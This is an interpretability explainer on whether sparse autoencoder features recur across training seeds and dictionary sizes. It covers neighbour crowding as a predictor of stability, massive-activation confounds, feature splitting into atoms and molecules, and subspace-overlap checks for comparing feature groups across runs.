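Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether one run is enough to predict which features will recur. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on a middle layer of Pythia-70m, each from a different random seed. They called a feature stable if it had a match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs, and unstable if it had no such match in either. They left out features that matched in only one other run, which makes the prediction easier.

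Their best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the mean cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\,\in\,N_{10}(i)}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here $N_{10}(i)$ is the set of those ten neighbours. The table gives each predictor's AUROC at $k = 64$, which is the same measure as the AUC in the probing experiments. A value of 0.816 means that a randomly chosen stable feature is more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 81.6% of the time.

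| Statistic from a single run | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| Reconstruction error added by removing the feature | 0.802 |
| Mean activation when the feature fires | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear across runs. They had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction but could choose among many directions in a crowded region. In the running example, the crowding scores, computed with two neighbours instead of ten, are 0.40 for A, 0.39 for D, 0.29 for C and 0.12 for B. Their finding suggests that B, which fires only on the task text, is the least likely of the four to reappear.

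Crowding and stability are both calculated from decoder cosines, so the link between them could be an artefact. To test this, the researchers rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves every cosine within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the other. No match then reached a similarity of 0.7, so they labelled the same share of features as stable as before, choosing those with the highest similarities. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501.

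The rotation also misaligns the crowded regions of the two dictionaries, so it can't rule out that a crowded feature passes by matching some other feature in the same region. Lim and colleagues tested this by checking whether matched features fire on the same tokens, and the results are good evidence that the matches are real. The median correlation between the activations of a stable feature and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest among the most crowded features, where a wrong match would have been easiest to make.

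Fewer features were stable in less sparse SAEs. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Most features at $k = 256$ never fired, but even among those that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable. Adjusting the threshold for each $k$ did not eliminate the difference. A possible reason is that 256 active features are half as many as the 512 entries in the activation vector, which leaves many equally good ways to combine them. The six statistics together also predicted stability less well at $k = 256$, with an AUROC of 0.708.

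All the runs used the same text in the same order, which probably makes their features easier to match. The predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models without refitting. On GPT-2 its AUROC was 0.414, worse than chance, but rose to 0.772 after the researchers rescaled each statistic to GPT-2's range. Crowding is therefore a useful warning sign when a second run isn't feasible, but a poor substitute for one.

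### A recurring feature may not matter for the task

A feature may reappear in every training run and still be irrelevant to the task, as a feature for full stops might be to biology questions. Features with large effects can also fail to reappear. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing them damaged next-token prediction. In five of the ten models they tested, the top 50 features recurred at average rates of 5% to 11%, compared with 47% to 63% for the whole dictionary.

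They traced this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that many models produce, often on the first token of a text. These put most of the variation in the activation vectors along a single direction. A TopK SAE can build that direction from many sets of features whose other components cancel out, and each training run finds a different set. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the output, so the feature ranks high.

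Only about 1% of features play this role, which explains how Gerasimov and colleagues could find that stable features matter more in general. In their test, removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many random unstable ones. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, the top 50 features in the affected models recurred at rates of 73% to 99.5%. Excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking also worked, without retraining. The two Gemma-2 models did not have the problem.

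Filtering by stability also risks discarding rare features. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. They found five features for functional sites, such as places where a protein binds zinc, and checked them against curated annotations. A stability threshold would have discarded four of the five.

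### How dictionary size changes the neighbours

Researchers can also retrain with a different number of features. SAE stitching adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Bussmann and Leask did this in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, using GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. Of the larger SAE's features, 657 had no match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the smaller one, and adding them one at a time reduced the error in 628 cases. One of these fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterpart, with a similarity of 0.35, fired on words such as "suggest". Of the other 879 features, 598 increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented.

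A larger dictionary therefore adds both new features and finer versions of old ones, and both can change a neighbour list. Bussmann and Leask found that a single weekday feature in their smallest SAE became separate features for each day in one with 49,152 features. The weekday feature was close to the average of these day features. Its five nearest neighbours in the small SAE might include other calendar features, while a day feature's five nearest neighbours in the large SAE might all be other days. Similarity thresholds don't carry over reliably between models either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the cut-off between new and similar features is 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

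Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, predict that close neighbours can separate again as dictionaries grow. They assume that a model builds its vectors from a fixed list of basic directions, called atoms, and uses only a few at a time. Under further conditions on the data and the training, they prove that a dictionary of size $m$ recovers every atom $i$ that satisfies

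$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, the atoms are ordered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. As $m$ grows, the sum on the right shrinks and the dictionary recovers rarer atoms. The guarantee covers only a small part of a dictionary, but in the experiments about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features.

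When a dictionary is too small, or allows too few active features, it blends atoms that often occur together into what Peng and colleagues call molecules. In an SAE with 2,048 features, one decoder vector was roughly 0.85 times the direction for words starting with "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for words starting with "a". Another combined the "ap" and "a" directions with weights of 0.84 and 0.34. If the three directions are perpendicular, the shared "a" component gives the two features a cosine of 0.36 × 0.34 = 0.12. An SAE with enough capacity can learn the three directions separately, which removes this similarity.

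Among 22 features for word prefixes, the median cosine between pairs fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features to 0.008 in one with 131,072. Cosines between random vectors of this dimension have a standard deviation of 0.018, so the typical pair in the larger SAE was no more similar than a random pair.

If this holds generally, methods that find split variants by decoder similarity work best on dictionaries that are too small or too sparse, and find fewer of them as dictionaries improve. A feature without close neighbours may still belong to a family, and co-activation is then a better guide, because a general feature such as "a" should fire whenever a specific one such as "ab" does. Peng and colleagues used correlations between activations to extract 114,762 such parent–child pairs in their largest SAE for one model.

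So far, the evidence for this comes from only one set of prefix features in an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. The larger SAE also had 128 active features per text instead of 64, so its size may not be the cause. In a related experiment, smaller SAEs stopped losing the general "a" feature once they had as many active features as the largest. The split into atoms and molecules also treats the largest SAE's features as the atoms, but an even larger SAE might divide them further.

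The result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that crowded features are stable, because Lim and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size. A blended feature could reappear with every seed at one size and still separate at a larger one, so testing a second seed is no substitute for testing a second size.

### Repeating the analysis on a second SAE

1. Train a second SAE from a different seed, on as much text as the first and preferably in a different order, or find a published one of another size. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement among them may be misleadingly high.
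2. Repeat the scoring, the intervention tests and the grouping with the same texts and settings.
3. Match the features on the first task list to the second SAE by decoder cosine, and confirm that the matches fire on the same tokens. Then count how many of the matches are also on the second task list, since a feature can reappear and still score low. Random features with similar firing rates provide a baseline.
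4. Compare the groups by their members, using Jaccard similarity after matching, and by the subspaces they span.

One extra training run is a coarse test, since a feature that reappears in half of runs has a 50% chance of passing. With two extra runs, its chance of passing both falls to 25%.

The subspace comparison is needed because two runs can describe the same region with different features. Suppose a group in one run consists of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a group in the other consists of (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No cosine between the groups exceeds 0.67, so no members match at 0.7, yet both groups span the same three-dimensional space. A simple measure of overlap is

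$$\frac{1}{r}\,\big\|\mathbf{U}^{\top}\mathbf{V}\big\|_F^2$$

The columns of $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, each of dimension $r$, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces, as in this example, and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $r/d$, which is 0.004 for ten dimensions out of 2,304. Groups from dictionaries of different sizes may span different numbers of dimensions. Dividing by the smaller number then gives the share of the smaller subspace that lies inside the larger one.

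Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together occupy much the same subspace in every run, even though the individual features differ. But that subspace covers roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so the result is little evidence about whether a group of ten features would survive retraining. Jedryszek and Crook tested the four functional-site features that a stability threshold would have discarded, plus another unstable feature for zinc binding, and found no evidence of shared subspaces behind them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent than single features, but researchers still need to check this for each group.

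If both the members and the subspace recur, the group can keep its feature labels. If only the subspace recurs, it is safer to ablate or steer within the subspace as a whole and avoid basing explanations on single features. If neither recurs, the two groups may still have the same effect on the output, so it is worth running the planned intervention with each group on the same prompts before discarding the result.
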